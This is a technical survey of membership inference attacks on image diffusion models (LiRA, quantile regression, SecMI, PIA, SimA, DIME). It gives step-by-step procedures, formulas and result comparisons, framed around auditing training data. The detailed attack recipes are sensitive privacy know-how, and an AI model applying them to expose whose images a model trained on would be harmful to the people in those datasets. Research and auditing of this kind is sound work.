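*Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) describes an offline form of LiRA for classifiers that needs less computation. It uses only OUT models to estimate how often a model that had not trained on the image would give a score at least as suggestive of membership. For a diffusion model, that means a loss at least as low as l*. The attacker can reuse the same shadow models for any number of new images. Offline LiRA also comes close to the evidence that Zhang and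 colleagues say a court would need, because it estimates the chance of a false accusation over one particular picture. The accuracy of that estimate depends on how closely the shadow models resemble the target.

Even the offline form is impractical for large image generators. One training run of Stable Diffusion cost about $600,000, so 16 shadow copies would cost nearly $10 million. *Towards More Realistic Membership Inference Attacks on Large Diffusion Models* (2023) treats shadow models as too expensive for a model of that size, but notes that attacks using only the loss are generally weaker.

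### Quantile regression: learning the threshold from non-members

Tang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks on Diffusion Models via Quantile Regression*, looked for a way to give each image its own threshold without training any diffusion models. They compare how one model scores different images it has not trained on, rather than how different models score one image. If the attacker can predict from an image's appearance the range of scores it would get as a non-member, a score below that range suggests membership.

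The attacker gathers public images from the same source as the training set, scores each with the target model, and trains a small network q_α to predict a low threshold for each image z. At α = 0.01, only 1% of non-members resembling z should score below q_α(z). The training objective that produces such a threshold is the pinball loss. For an image with score ℓ and predicted threshold q, it equals

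(1 − α) · (q − ℓ) if ℓ ≤ q, and α · (ℓ − q) if ℓ > q

With α = 0.01, the training penalty for a threshold that is too high is 99 times the penalty for one that is too low by the same amount. The network therefore learns to set thresholds that only about one score in a hundred falls below. To test a suspect image, the attacker computes its score and classifies the image as a member if the score is no higher than the threshold q_α.

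Single networks of this kind proved unreliable, so Tang and colleagues trained seven, each with only 5,666 parameters, on random resamples of the public images and took a majority vote. They also replaced the plain loss with SecMI's score, which involves no random noise. That score is computed from the denoiser's outputs, so grey-box access is enough, although Tang and colleagues assume an attacker who has the diffusion model's parameters.

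The preparation is quick. On Tiny ImageNet, scoring the public images took 8 minutes on one graphics processor, and training the seven networks took 28 minutes. Tang and colleagues estimate that an attack with six shadow models would need 12 days. Their attacker also doesn't need to know how the developer trained the target model.

On CIFAR-10, the attack identified 99.94% of members at 1% FPR, compared with 9.6% for a single threshold on the same score. At 0.1% FPR, it identified 99.86%, compared with 0.7% for the single threshold. Results on CIFAR-100, STL-10 and Tiny ImageNet were just as high. Tang and colleagues also attacked much smaller diffusion models, whose scores for members and non-members looked almost identical overall. The attack still worked well on STL-10 but less well on Tiny ImageNet.

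These numbers are hard to reconcile with other published results. Nasr and colleagues caught 71% of members at 1% FPR using full shadow models and the plain loss. Joseph and Hoshen (2026) present 62% on CIFAR-10 as double what existing attacks achieve, but they did not test quantile regression. The attacks targeted different models, which may account for some of the gap. But a threshold based on an image's appearance can catch nearly every member only if a very small network predicts non-members' scores from the image very precisely and membership explains almost all of the remaining variation. The result needs independent replication before an auditor relies on it.

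The method also depends on which public images the attacker uses. Tang and colleagues drew the public images and the members at random from the same dataset, so the two groups were alike. With a commercial model, the attacker would have to guess what kinds of images the developer collected. If the public images are easier or harder to denoise than non-members that resemble the suspect image, the learned thresholds will be wrong, and the false-positive rate will differ from the α the attacker chose.

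## SecMI and PIA: removing the random noise from the test

The loss attack's score depends on a random draw of noise, and averaging over many draws takes many queries. Two grey-box attacks, SecMI and PIA, instead use noise that the target model predicts, so an image always gets the same score. Duan and colleagues introduced SecMI (Step-wise Error Comparing Membership Inference). Kong, Duan and colleagues (2024) followed with PIA (Proximal Initialization Attack), which needs only two queries per image, in *An Efficient Membership Inference Attack for the Diffusion Model by Proximal Initialization*. The two papers share four authors, so an independent comparison is useful, and Joseph and Hoshen published one in October 2026.

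### DDIM: denoising and noising without random draws

Both attacks rely on a method that Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, developed to generate pictures faster. The method, DDIM, works with any model trained by the recipe of Ho and colleagues. At each step the program first estimates the clean image from the noisy one:

x̂_0(x_t, t) = (x_t − √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε_θ(x_t, t)) / √ᾱ_t

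This is the usual mixing formula solved for x_0, with the predicted noise in place of the true noise. The program then mixes the estimate with the same predicted noise, but at a lower noise level s:

x_s = √ᾱ_s · x̂_0(x_t, t) + √(1 − ᾱ_s) · ε_θ(x_t, t)

The original procedure of Ho and colleagues adds a little fresh random noise after each step. DDIM adds none, so the starting noise determines the finished picture. DDIM can also skip noise levels, and Song and colleagues found that 20 to 100 steps gave pictures comparable to those from 1,000.

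DDIM inversion uses the second formula in the other direction, with s larger than t. Starting from a clean image, the program repeatedly predicts the noise and mixes in a little more of it until the image reaches the target noise level. The result depends only on the image and the model.

Inversion does not exactly undo denoising. That would require the noise that the model predicts at the noisier point, which the program hasn't reached yet. As *DIA* (2025) notes, the program uses the prediction from the cleaner point instead. The resulting error shrinks as the steps get smaller. When Song and colleagues converted CIFAR-10 test images fully to noise and back, the mean squared error per pixel value (on a scale from 0 to 1) was 0.014 with 10 steps, 0.0009 with 100 and 0.0001 with 1,000. SecMI measures an error of this kind, on the assumption that it is smaller for members.

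### SecMI: one step up and one step back

In training, a diffusion model learns to match, at every noise level, the slightly cleaner image from which the noisy one came. Duan and colleagues wanted to measure how far the model misses for one particular image. But both the true cleaner image and the model's version of it involve random draws, and averaging over enough of them would take many queries. They replaced the random steps with DDIM steps:

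1. Carry the suspect image x_0 to noise level t by DDIM inversion. Call the result x̃_t.
2. Take one more inversion step, to a slightly noisier level t + k.
3. Take one denoising step back to level t. Call the result x̃′_t.
4. Compute the score, called the t-error: ‖x̃′_t − x̃_t‖².

A low t-error counts as evidence of membership.

A little algebra shows what the score measures. Let ε_1 be the noise that the model predicts at x̃_t and ε_2 the noise it predicts one step higher. Substituting the DDIM formulas into steps 2 and 3, the estimate of the clean image cancels, leaving

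x̃′_t − x̃_t = c · (ε_1 − ε_2), where c = √ᾱ_t · √((1 − ᾱ_{t+k}) / ᾱ_{t+k}) − √(1 − ᾱ_t)

The factor c depends only on the two noise levels, so it is the same for every image and does not affect their ranking. SecMI therefore compares two noise predictions made at neighbouring points on one path. If the predictions agree, the step back returns exactly to where the step up began.

Do and Alabi give a reason to expect predictions at the two noise levels to agree more closely for members. The best possible denoiser for a fixed training set predicts noise from a weighted average of the training images, giving more weight to those more likely to have produced the noisy input. For a member with little noise added, nearly all the weight falls on the member itself at both levels, so the predictions agree. For a non-member, the average usually combines several similar images, and the combination changes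 with the noise level.

However, SecMI can fail when a non-member resembles one training image so closely that nearly all the weight falls on that image at both levels. The two predictions then agree and the t-error is close to zero, even though the model is reconstructing the wrong picture. A low t-error therefore shows that the model's predictions are consistent but doesn't guarantee that they are right.

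Duan and colleagues also prove that the t-error converges to the error they originally wanted to measure as the model's noise predictions become perfect. But a model with perfect predictions would make no errors on members or non-members, so the evidence that the t-error can tell them apart comes from experiments rather than the proof.

### What SecMI costs and what it found

Duan and colleagues set t = 100 and moved in steps of 10. Reaching level 100 takes 10 queries, at levels 0, 10, 20, ..., 90. The step up and the step back take one query each, for a total of 12. With steps of 1, the attack would take 102 queries. The attack still worked well with only 3 queries, using a single step from level 0 to level 100. Varying t between 50 and 150 also made little difference.

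SecMI has two versions. The threshold version adds up the squared differences over the whole image and compares the total with a threshold. The neural version keeps the absolute difference at every pixel and feeds this map to a ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, which learns to recognise the maps of members. Duan and colleagues trained this classifier on 20% of the members and 20% of the non-members, which on CIFAR-10 is 5,000 images of each.

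They tested both versions on four datasets, with the same half-and-half split of members and non-members.

| Dataset | Threshold version, AUC | Threshold version, TPR at 1% FPR | Neural version, AUC | Neural version, TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.881 | 9.11% | 0.951 | 37.98% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.868 | 9.26% | 0.940 | 30.17% |
| STL-10 | 0.881 | 10.87% | 0.950 | 26.66% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.894 | 12.67% | 0.956 | 29.77% |

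The threshold version has a high AUC but identifies few members when the false positive rate (FPR) must be low. At 0.1% FPR, it identified only 0.66% of CIFAR-10's members, while the neural version identified 7.59%.

Duan and colleagues say the neural version can't be compared fairly with other attacks because they evaluated it on slightly fewer images. The difference in what the attacker must know seems more important. An attacker with 5,000 confirmed members already has a fifth of the training set. A company auditing its own model can supply that many, but an artist usually can't. The threshold version also needs labelled images, but only to set one number, while the neural version trains a ResNet-18 with millions of weights.

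The results also depend on how the developer trained the target model. Joseph and Hoshen trained models on STL-10 for about 4,000 passes over 50,000 images, with random flips, and SecMI's AUC was 0.68 instead of 0.88. When they trained without flips, which they describe as common in earlier tests, the AUC rose to 0.91. The number of passes matters too. On CIFAR-10, SecMI's AUC was 0.88 after about 4,000 passes but 0.74 after 2,000, and its TPR at 1% FPR fell from 10.2% to 3.6%. Few developers would train a large general model for thousands of passes over the same images.

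### SecMI without the original caption

For latent models such as Stable Diffusion, the attacker encodes the image, runs all the DDIM steps on the latent and gives the denoiser a caption at each step. Duan and colleagues tested how much the caption matters by fine-tuning Stable Diffusion on two small datasets, 2,500 images from MS-COCO and 416 Pokémon pictures. They then ran the threshold version of the attack with the original captions, with empty ones and, for MS-COCO, with captions written by BLIP, a program that describes images.

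| Fine-tuning set | Caption supplied | AUC | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| MS-COCO | Original | 0.875 | 13.98% |
| MS-COCO | Empty | 0.720 | 6.04% |
| MS-COCO | Written by BLIP | 0.820 | 9.40% |
| Pokémon | Original | 0.891 | 7.20% |
| Pokémon | Empty | 0.860 | 11.06% |

On MS-COCO, leaving the caption empty lowered the attack's AUC, and using machine-written captions recovered almost two-thirds of that loss. A photographer without the original caption can therefore still run the attack with a plausible description.

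The empty caption weakened the attack much less on the Pokémon pictures. Duan and colleagues attribute this to the collection's uniform style, which makes the captions less informative. The TPR even rose when they removed the captions, but that number is unreliable because there were only 417 non-members. A 1% FPR therefore allows only four false alarms, and a few unusual images can move the threshold a long way.

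Joseph and Hoshen found a similar effect with class labels, which simpler models use in place of captions. Giving the correct label to a model trained with labels raised SecMI's AUC from 0.62 to 0.68 and PIA's from 0.75 to 0.85.

### PIA: replacing the path with a single jump

SecMI spends 10 of its 12 queries on reaching level 100, because inversion predicts the noise afresh at every step. PIA avoids this by keeping the noise fixed. Kong and colleagues start from a property of DDIM's noising process when the clean image is known. In its deterministic form, the quantity

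(x_t − √ᾱ_t · x_0) / √(1 − ᾱ_t)

has the same value at every noise level. This quantity is simply the noise in x_t, since it comes from solving the mixing formula for ε. Given the clean image and any other point x_k on the path, an attacker can therefore compute every remaining point without querying the model:

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x_0 + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · (x_k − √ᾱ_k · x_0) / √(1 − ᾱ_k)

The attacker still has to choose the path, which amounts to choosing the noise. Kong and colleagues take it from the model's output on the clean image. The attack has three steps:

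1. Send the clean image to the denoiser with the label t = 0. Call the output e = ε_θ(x_0, 0).
2. Mix this output into the image at a higher level: x_t = √ᾱ_t · x_0 + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · e.
3. Send x_t to the denoiser at level t and compare the new output with e.

The score is

R_t = ‖e − ε_θ(x_t, t)‖_p

and a low value counts as evidence of membership. Kong and colleagues derive it by taking one DDIM denoising step from x_t and measuring the distance from the path. As with SecMI, the clean image cancels, leaving the difference between two noise predictions times a constant, which they drop. The attack costs two queries, a sixth of SecMI's 12.

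R_t is close to the ordinary training loss, with e in place of randomly drawn noise. Kong and colleagues argue that a random draw may not be the noise the model fits best, and that the model probably fits an image best at t = 0, the level closest to the original. This argument is in some tension with how the model is trained, because training adds a little noise even at the cleanest level. PIA's first query therefore contains an image slightly cleaner than any the denoiser trained on at that level.

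PIA is less exposed to the weakness described for SecMI. Suppose again that the model reconstructs one wrong training image, y, in both queries. The ideal denoiser's outputs would then differ by

√(ᾱ_t / (1 − ᾱ_t)) · (x_0 − y)

so with the ordinary Euclidean distance, R_t would be proportional to the distance between the suspect image and y. It would be zero only if the two were the same picture. Real denoisers only approximate this ideal, but the calculation suggests one reason why PIA might produce fewer confident false alarms.

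The subscript p is the exponent used to combine the differences at individual pixels. The attack raises each absolute difference to the power p, adds the results and takes the p-th root of the sum. A larger p gives more weight to the largest differences. Kong and colleagues tried values from 1 to 7, found that performance declined above 5, and used 4.

### PIAN and the size of the predicted noise

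The output e need not have the same overall size as the Gaussian noise used in training. PIAN, the normalised version of PIA, rescales it before mixing:

ê = √(2/π) · e / (average absolute value of e)

The factor √(2/π), about 0.80, is the average absolute value of standard Gaussian noise. Kong and colleagues print the factor inverted, as √(π/2), which would make the average 1.25, so anyone implementing the attack from the paper should check this line. PIAN then uses ê instead of e in both the mixing and the score. Rescaling corrects only the average size of the values, which may still have the wrong distribution or form patterns that random noise would not.

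Kong and colleagues tested the attacks on the same kind of CIFAR-10 model as Duan and colleagues. Joseph and Hoshen later trained their own model. The two sets of results are close for every attack except PIA.

| Attack | Kong and colleagues, AUC | Kong and colleagues, TPR at 1% FPR | Joseph and Hoshen, AUC | Joseph and Hoshen, TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training loss | 0.847 (1 query) | 6.85% | 0.854 (20 queries) | 7.35% |
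| SecMI (12 queries) | 0.881 | 9.11% | 0.882 | 10.20% |
| PIA (2 queries) | 0.885 | 13.7% | 0.919 | 25.80% |
| PIAN (2 queries) | 0.878 | 31.2% | 0.893 | 30.90% |

Even when averaged over 20 random draws of noise, the loss attack did worse than SecMI and PIA, so random noise does not seem to be its main weakness here. SecMI and PIA must also benefit from checking whether two of the model's own predictions agree, while the loss attack compares one prediction with noise the model did not produce.

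Image difficulty skews the scores of SecMI and PIA, as it does those of the loss attack. In *Enhancing Membership Inference Attacks on Diffusion Models from a Frequency-Domain Perspective*, Lian, Cai and colleagues (2025) found that all three attacks give higher scores to images with more fine detail.

PIAN's advantage at 1% FPR on CIFAR-10 did not carry over to Stable Diffusion. On the original model, Kong and colleagues got an AUC of 0.567 for PIAN and 0.705 for PIA, though that test drew members and non-members from different collections, as SecMI's did. Kong and colleagues recommend PIA as the default and suggest that rescaling may be too crude to turn the output into Gaussian noise.

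They also checked whether an attacker can choose the threshold without knowing any of the target's members. They trained four CIFAR-10 models on different random halves of the data, picked PIA's threshold on one of them for a 1% FPR, and applied it to the other three. The average FPR was 1.1%, and the TPR was 16.8%, compared with 16.5% on the first model. So the threshold transfers well if the attacker can train a shadow model in the same way and on the same kind of data. PIAN's threshold transferred too, but PIAN identified only 19.0% of members in these runs, compared with 31.2% in the main test. Its advantage over PIA therefore varies between experiments.

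Other methods still use PIA as a component because it takes little computation. *MGE* (2026), a method for extracting training images from a model, uses PIA's score as a guide because it balances efficiency and accuracy. *Dataset Usage Inference without Shadow Models or Held-out Data* (2026) uses the scores from SecMI, PIA and several other attacks to audit whole datasets.

### Choosing PIA's noise level

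PIA has one important setting, the level t of the second query. Kong and colleagues used 200 for models of the kind Ho and colleagues built and 500 for Stable Diffusion, but 500 is a poor choice, at least for fine-tuned models. Joseph and Hoshen fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on 416 Pokémon pictures and ran PIA without captions. At t = 500, its AUC was 0.699. They then used shadow models to choose a level of about 250 to 300, which raised the AUC to 0.945 and the TPR at 1% FPR from 19.7% to 61.3%.

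They repeated the test on models fine-tuned on 2,500 images from MS-COCO and 2,500 from Flickr30k, a collection of captioned photographs:

| Attack, without captions | Pokémon: AUC, TPR at 1% FPR | MS-COCO: AUC, TPR at 1% FPR | Flickr30k: AUC, TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training loss (10 queries) | 0.848, 28.4% | 0.766, 7.2% | 0.780, 10.1% |
| SecMI | 0.836, 15.1% | 0.783, 6.8% | 0.811, 7.4% |
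| PIA at t = 500 | 0.699, 19.7% | 0.541, 2.8% | 0.547, 2.0% |
| PIA at the tuned level | 0.945, 61.3% | 0.756, 17.4% | 0.742, 17.1% |
| PIAN | 0.533, 1.9% | 0.692, 13.9% | 0.692, 12.4% |

An auditor using the default setting would have concluded that PIA barely works on the MS-COCO and Flickr30k models. At the tuned level, PIA identified more members at 1% FPR than any other attack in the table, although SecMI had the higher AUC on those two models. PIAN failed only on the Pokémon model, so its failure on the original Stable Diffusion doesn't mean it can't work on any latent model.

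The difference between 200 and 500 is partly due to the two models' different noise schedules. At t = 200 on the schedule of Ho and colleagues, the image has a weight of about 0.81 and the noise about 0.58. Stable Diffusion's schedule has similar weights, 0.80 and 0.60, at t = 275, in the middle of the tuned range. At t = 500 its weights are about 0.53 and 0.85, so the second query contains much less of the image. The tuned mixture is close to the one at which the loss attack of Matsumoto and colleagues worked best, so it is a reasonable starting point for an attacker who can't tune the setting.

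Shadow models are impractical for a large generator trained from scratch but practical for a small fine-tune. The attacker downloads the same base model and trains it on similar pictures, which took 7,500 steps for the Pokémon collection. The Pokémon, MS-COCO and Flickr30k fine-tunes are also easy to attack. The MS-COCO and Flickr30k models each trained for 150,000 steps on 2,500 images, or at least 60 passes over the data, and Joseph and Hoshen call this the "overfitting" setting.

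The attacks have a more basic limit when the developer trains the model differently. A network can output the clean image or the velocity (the clean image minus the noise) instead of the noise. Whichever one it outputs, training can measure the error in any of the three. Joseph and Hoshen trained nine models on CIFAR-100 to cover every combination, and converted the outputs to noise predictions where an attack needed them.

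SecMI's AUC was about 0.95 when the training loss measured error in the noise. It fell to between 0.70 and 0.75 when the loss measured error in the velocity, as it does for many newer image generators, and to 0.51 or 0.52 when it measured error in the clean image. Part of the decline may come from SecMI's fixed noise level. Joseph and Hoshen kept SecMI's standard settings throughout, but found that the loss attack worked best at a higher noise level for velocity training than for noise training, and at a still higher level for clean-image training.

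PIA, whose noise level they did tune for each training loss, performed better on most of the models. When the network output noise or velocity, PIA's AUC was about 0.99 with the noise loss, 0.96 with the velocity loss and 0.73 with the clean-image loss. When the network output the clean image, the AUC was between 0.50 and 0.64 under all three losses. A likely cause is that PIA makes its first query at the clean end, where the weight of the noise is almost zero. Converting an estimate of the clean image into a noise prediction means dividing by that weight, so even a small error in the estimate becomes very large.

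## SimA and DIME: attacks derived from the ideal denoiser

SecMI and PIA test whether two of a model's noise predictions agree, and are supported mainly by experiments. Two later grey-box attacks, SimA and DIME, are derived from a formula for the exact output of a denoiser that has fully minimised its training loss on any finite training set. The formula shows where membership would be detectable. SimA measures the size of the predicted noise, which takes one query. DIME also estimates the spread of the training images that influence the prediction.

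### The ideal denoiser

Suppose the training set is x_1, …, x_n and the denoiser receives a noisy input g at level t. Write σ_t for √(1 − ᾱ_t), the weight of the noise. By the mixing formula, training image x_i can have produced g only if the noise was exactly

(g − √ᾱ_t · x_i) / σ_t

Any training image could be the source, each with a different noise. The denoiser must give a single answer, and the one with the lowest expected squared error is the average of all these possible noises, each weighted by the probability that its image was the source. Training picks every image equally often and the noise is Gaussian, so that probability is

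r_i(g) = exp(−‖g − √ᾱ_t · x_i‖² / 2σ_t²) / Σ_j exp(−‖g − √ᾱ_t · x_j‖² / 2σ_t²)

This is a softmax over squared distances: images close to the input get nearly all the weight, and the preference for the closest one sharpens as the noise level falls. The weights add up to 1, so the average simplifies to

ε*(g, t) = (g − √ᾱ_t · Σ_i r_i(g) · x_i) / σ_t

The ideal denoiser therefore subtracts a weighted average of training images from its input and rescales the remainder.

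This result is older than the attacks. *On Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2023) states it for the model of Ho and colleagues and for a later design, and credits earlier derivations. *Two Calm Ends and the Wild Middle* (2026) calls the ideal denoiser the "empirical optimal denoiser", to distinguish it from the denoiser that would be best for the whole distribution behind the training set. That second denoiser would treat members and non-members alike. Real networks fall between the two, and membership inference depends on how close they are to the empirical one.

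Now suppose an attacker adds no noise to a suspect image x and only scales it as the mixing formula would, so that g = √ᾱ_t · x. The ideal output is

√ᾱ_t · (x − Σ_i r_i(g) · x_i) / σ_t

If x is a member with no close neighbours and the noise level is low, almost all the weight falls on x. The weighted average is then close to x, and the output is close to zero. If x is not a member, the weight falls on other images. If all of it falls on one image, y, the output at t = 100 on Ho and colleagues' noise schedule is about three times the difference between x and y.

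### SimA: the size of the predicted noise

Rao and colleagues turned this into the simplest attack in the grey-box family. The attacker sends the clean image with the label t and measures the size of the output:

A(x, t) = ‖ε_θ(x, t)‖_p

A low value counts as evidence of membership. As in PIA, the exponent p is usually 4. SimA took 0.71 milliseconds per CIFAR-10 image on one GPU, while SecMI took 8.45.

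SimA sends the image to the model unscaled, so the ideal output for a member is not quite zero. The remainder is (1 − √ᾱ_t)/σ_t times the image, or about 16% of it at t = 100. Pixel values run from −1 to 1, so a picture with strong blacks and whites leaves a larger remainder than a grey one, whether or not the model trained on it. The remainder shrinks at lower noise levels.

Rao and colleagues found the strongest signal between about t = 10 and t = 300, depending on the dataset and the noise schedule, although in theory the lowest noise level should work best. At the lowest levels, training inputs lie so close to the training images that the network has learned little about the space between them, and its output there is erratic. At high levels, the weighted average covers so many images that it no longer depends on any one of them.

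Rao and colleagues also describe SimA as the loss attack with the random noise set to zero. Zero is the most likely value of Gaussian noise, and they argue that the model overfits most visibly there. But the noise for a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values and a typical length of about 55, so draws near zero almost never occur. SimA therefore gives the network a much cleaner image than those it was trained on at that noise level.

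Their variant SimA-MC (for Monte Carlo) uses ordinary noisy inputs. It mixes n random draws of noise ε_k into the image and averages the sizes of the outputs:

A_MC(x, t) = (1/n) · Σ_k ‖ε_θ(√ᾱ_t · x + σ_t · ε_k, t)‖

The ideal output is now the added noise for a member, but for a non-member it also contains a displacement towards the wrong training images, which makes it larger on average. The attack takes n queries, and Rao and colleagues used 10 or 30.

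### Two training points and a misleading midpoint

A small output means only that the suspect image is close to a weighted average of training images, which can happen even if the image was not in the training set. Rao and colleagues expected some false alarms for this reason but thought they would be rare, because the average of several photographs seldom looks like a photograph. Do and Alabi took the possibility more seriously and designed DIME to account for it.

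Instead of asking how far x lies from the weighted average, they pick one training image at random, with probabilities r_i, and ask how far x lies from that. With Y standing for the chosen image multiplied by √ᾱ_t, the expected squared distance splits exactly into two parts:

E‖Y − √ᾱ_t · x‖² = ‖E[Y] − √ᾱ_t · x‖² + (total variance of Y)

The first part, the squared bias, is σ_t² times the squared length of the ideal output. The second part, which Do and Alabi call crowding, is the spread of the training images that share the weight. Both are close to zero for an isolated member at low noise.

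They illustrate the need for the second part with a training set of just two points, −1 and +1. Take ᾱ_t = 0.8, so that σ_t² = 0.2. For a candidate x, the weights are then proportional to exp(−2(x − 1)²) for the point +1 and exp(−2(x + 1)²) for the point −1. The ideal denoiser gives these values:

| Candidate | SimA score | Bias² | Spread | Bias² + spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (member) | 0.24 | under 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
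| 0.5 (non-member) | 0.84 | 0.172 | 0.057 | 0.229 |
| 0 (non-member) | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

For the candidate at 0.5, about 98% of the weight falls on +1. The average is 0.96, well away from 0.5, so SimA correctly scores this candidate higher than the member. At 0, the two training points share the weight equally and their average is exactly 0. SimA therefore scores the midpoint lower than the real member, and any threshold that accepts the member also accepts the midpoint. The spread is largest at 0, and the sum ranks all three candidates correctly.

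The spread can also make a member look like a non-member. If the image has close neighbours in the training set, they receive some of the weight once there is enough noise, so the spread rises even though the model trained on the image.

### How DIME measures both terms

The attacker can't compute either term directly because the weights r_i depend on the whole training set. But the spread affects how the denoiser's output changes when its input moves slightly. Differentiating the ideal formula gives

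trace of the derivative = d/σ_t − spread/σ_t³

where d is the number of pixel values. The trace adds up how much each output value changes when the corresponding input value changes. If one training image holds all the weight, the average being subtracted stays fixed, so any change in the input passes straight through to the output. If several images share the weight, the average moves along with the input and cancels part of the change.

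DIME estimates the trace with random perturbations, a standard technique known as Hutchinson's estimator. The full procedure is:

1. Scale the suspect image to g = √ᾱ_t · x and query the denoiser once. Call the output e_0.
2. Draw a random vector z_k whose entries are each +1 or −1 with equal probability. Send g + γσ_t · z_k at the same level t and call the output e_k. The setting γ controls the size of the perturbation.
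3. Record the length ‖e_k‖ and the quantity z_k · (e_k − e_0) / (γσ_t), where the first dot is an inner product.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are q perturbed outputs. Average the lengths to get B̂ and the other quantities to get V̂.
5. Compute the score cos φ · B̂² + sin φ · V̂. Classify the image as a member if it is no higher than the threshold.

This takes q + 1 queries, so the minimum is two. Using entries of +1 and −1 gives every perturbation the same length and keeps the constant d/σ_t from adding random error to V̂.

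V̂ estimates the trace, so it falls as the spread rises. For the candidates 1, 0.5 and 0 in the example, the exact trace is 2.22, 1.60 and −6.71. Adding V̂ to the score with a positive weight would therefore lower the score as the spread rises, when it should raise it. To rank images by the expected squared distance, the score should be B̂² − σ_t · V̂. Do and Alabi don't fix the weights at these values. They search for the angle φ, along with t and γ, that gives the highest AUC on half of the labelled images, then report results on the other half. This search determines both the sign and the relative weight of V̂, so the calibration set matters more for DIME than for SimA.

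### What the two attacks found

Do and Alabi ran DIME and five earlier attacks on small models trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, STL-10 and CelebA. They also attacked Guided Diffusion, a public model that generates 256×256-pixel ImageNet images from class labels.

| Attack | Queries | CIFAR-10: AUC, TPR at 1% FPR | CelebA: AUC, TPR at 1% FPR | ImageNet: AUC, TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training loss | 1 | 0.844, 6.6% | 0.735, 5.7% | 0.806, 1.6% |
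| SecMI | 12 | 0.885, 10.5% | 0.780, 8.6% | 0.506, 0.9% |
| PIA | 2 | 0.886, 14.2% | 0.801, 9.8% | 0.699, 1.1% |
| SimA | 1 | 0.904, 14.1% | 0.782, 8.9% | 0.864, 7.2% |
| SimA-MC | 10 | 0.913, 17.0% | 0.821, 9.9% | 0.894, 9.3% |
| SimA-MC | 30 | 0.920, 16.1% | 0.830, 12.9% | 0.875, 1.9% |
| DIME | 2 | 0.915, 30.9% | 0.810, 11.6% | 0.925, 14.3% |
| DIME | 11 | 0.934, 47.2% | 0.846, 14.1% | 0.926, 15.3% |
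| DIME | 31 | 0.939, 50.8% | 0.863, 18.8% | 0.927, 15.3% |

On CIFAR-10, DIME's advantage over SimA-MC is mostly at low false-positive rates. With two queries, DIME has a slightly lower AUC than SimA-MC with 30 but identifies nearly twice as many members at 1% FPR. The advantage is smaller on the other datasets. On CelebA, two-query DIME identifies fewer members than SimA-MC with 30 queries, and on CIFAR-100 DIME's best TPR is 26.9%, compared with 19.0% for SimA-MC. Training with differential privacy, a method that limits the influence of any single image, reduced DIME's performance to near random guessing.

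Attack results on STL-10 also depend heavily on training. Do and Alabi trained their model for 18,000 steps on 10,000 images, and SimA reached an AUC of 0.986. Rao and colleagues trained theirs for the same number of steps on 50,000 images and got 0.867. If the batch sizes were the same, Do and Alabi's model was trained on each image five times as often. DIME's TPR of 98% on that model reflects an unusually easy target.

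The two papers report different results for SimA-MC on CIFAR-10, although both used the checkpoint that Duan and colleagues released. In the version that Rao and colleagues published in 2026, SimA-MC with 30 queries catches 44.6% of members at 1% FPR, while Do and Alabi report 16.1%. The AUCs are almost identical (0.924 and 0.920), so the results differ only at low false-positive rates. At these rates, Rao and colleagues also report much higher values than other researchers for older attacks: 23.8% for the loss attack, against 3% to 7.4% in other tests on similar models, and 33.2% for SecMI, against 9% to 10.5% in three other tests. Do and Alabi's figures are closer to the rest of the literature, so their comparison is probably more reliable. However, the only evidence that DIME catches about three times as many members as SimA-MC comes from DIME's own designers.

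The two papers disagree more on ImageNet. Rao and colleagues attacked the same public model and got an AUC of 0.827 and a TPR of 34.5% for SecMI, more than double DIME's best TPR. Do and Alabi found that SecMI performed close to chance. For SimA-MC, increasing the queries from 10 to 30 lowered the TPR in one paper and raised it in the other. Rao and colleagues think large images need many more than 30 noise draws, while Do and Alabi cite their smaller test set.

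Both papers also took their ImageNet non-members from ImageNetV2, a later collection built to match the original. The members and non-members therefore don't come from a random split of one dataset, though the two collections may match well.

### How far trained networks are from the ideal

A network that matched the ideal formula exactly would be useless as a generator, because it would only reproduce training images at the end of denoising. At low noise, its error would be almost zero on an isolated member and large on a non-member, so even the plain loss attack would separate them almost perfectly. On the real CIFAR-10 model, that attack has an AUC of only 0.844. The formula explains why membership can be detected, but the ranking of the attacks depends on how trained networks differ from it.

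The same is true of crowding. In the two-point example, SimA wrongly flags the midpoint as a member because the two training points get equal weight. Nearly equal weights are much less likely among real images. Suppose two training images lie at squared distances of 30 and 31 from a suspect CIFAR-10 image, so both differ from it by about 0.1 per colour value. At t = 100, the ideal denoiser gives the nearer one almost 80 times the weight of the other, so the weight is hardly spread at all. At t = 300, the ratio is only about 1.4, and several images can share the weight. This fits Do and Alabi's simulations with the exact formula, where DIME's lead over SimA-MC was largest at higher noise levels. It also means that DIME's success on real models doesn't prove that non-members often lie in crowds of training images. The measured trace may carry other information, such as how much fine texture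 an image has.

The gap between theory and practice is clearest in which noise level works best. The formula predicts the strongest signal at the lowest levels. On the small models, however, DIME works best at low noise levels but not the lowest, and its results change little from level to level. Guided Diffusion does match the prediction and leaks most at the lowest levels. Do and Alabi attribute the difference to size, since Guided Diffusion has about 550 million parameters and the small models about 35 million. At low noise, the ideal output jumps wherever the nearest training image changes, and a larger network can approximate these jumps more closely. This explanation is plausible, but Guided Diffusion also differs in resolution, training data and its use of class labels, so results from a single large model can't establish that size is the cause.

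Do and Alabi also cite the theorem that a large enough network can approximate any continuous function. The theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them or that a developer will train for long enough.

In *Early Signatures of Memorization in Diffusion Models*, Verma, Dileep and colleagues (2026) tracked the divergence of the score during training. This divergence is DIME's trace multiplied by −1/σ_t, and it measures how strongly the model pulls nearby points towards an image. They trained models on 512 to 4,096 small greyscale faces and on 2,048 to 8,192 CIFAR-10 images. The pull became stronger around training images than around held-out ones before the models generated any copies. This supports measuring the trace, even if crowding does not fully explain why it works.

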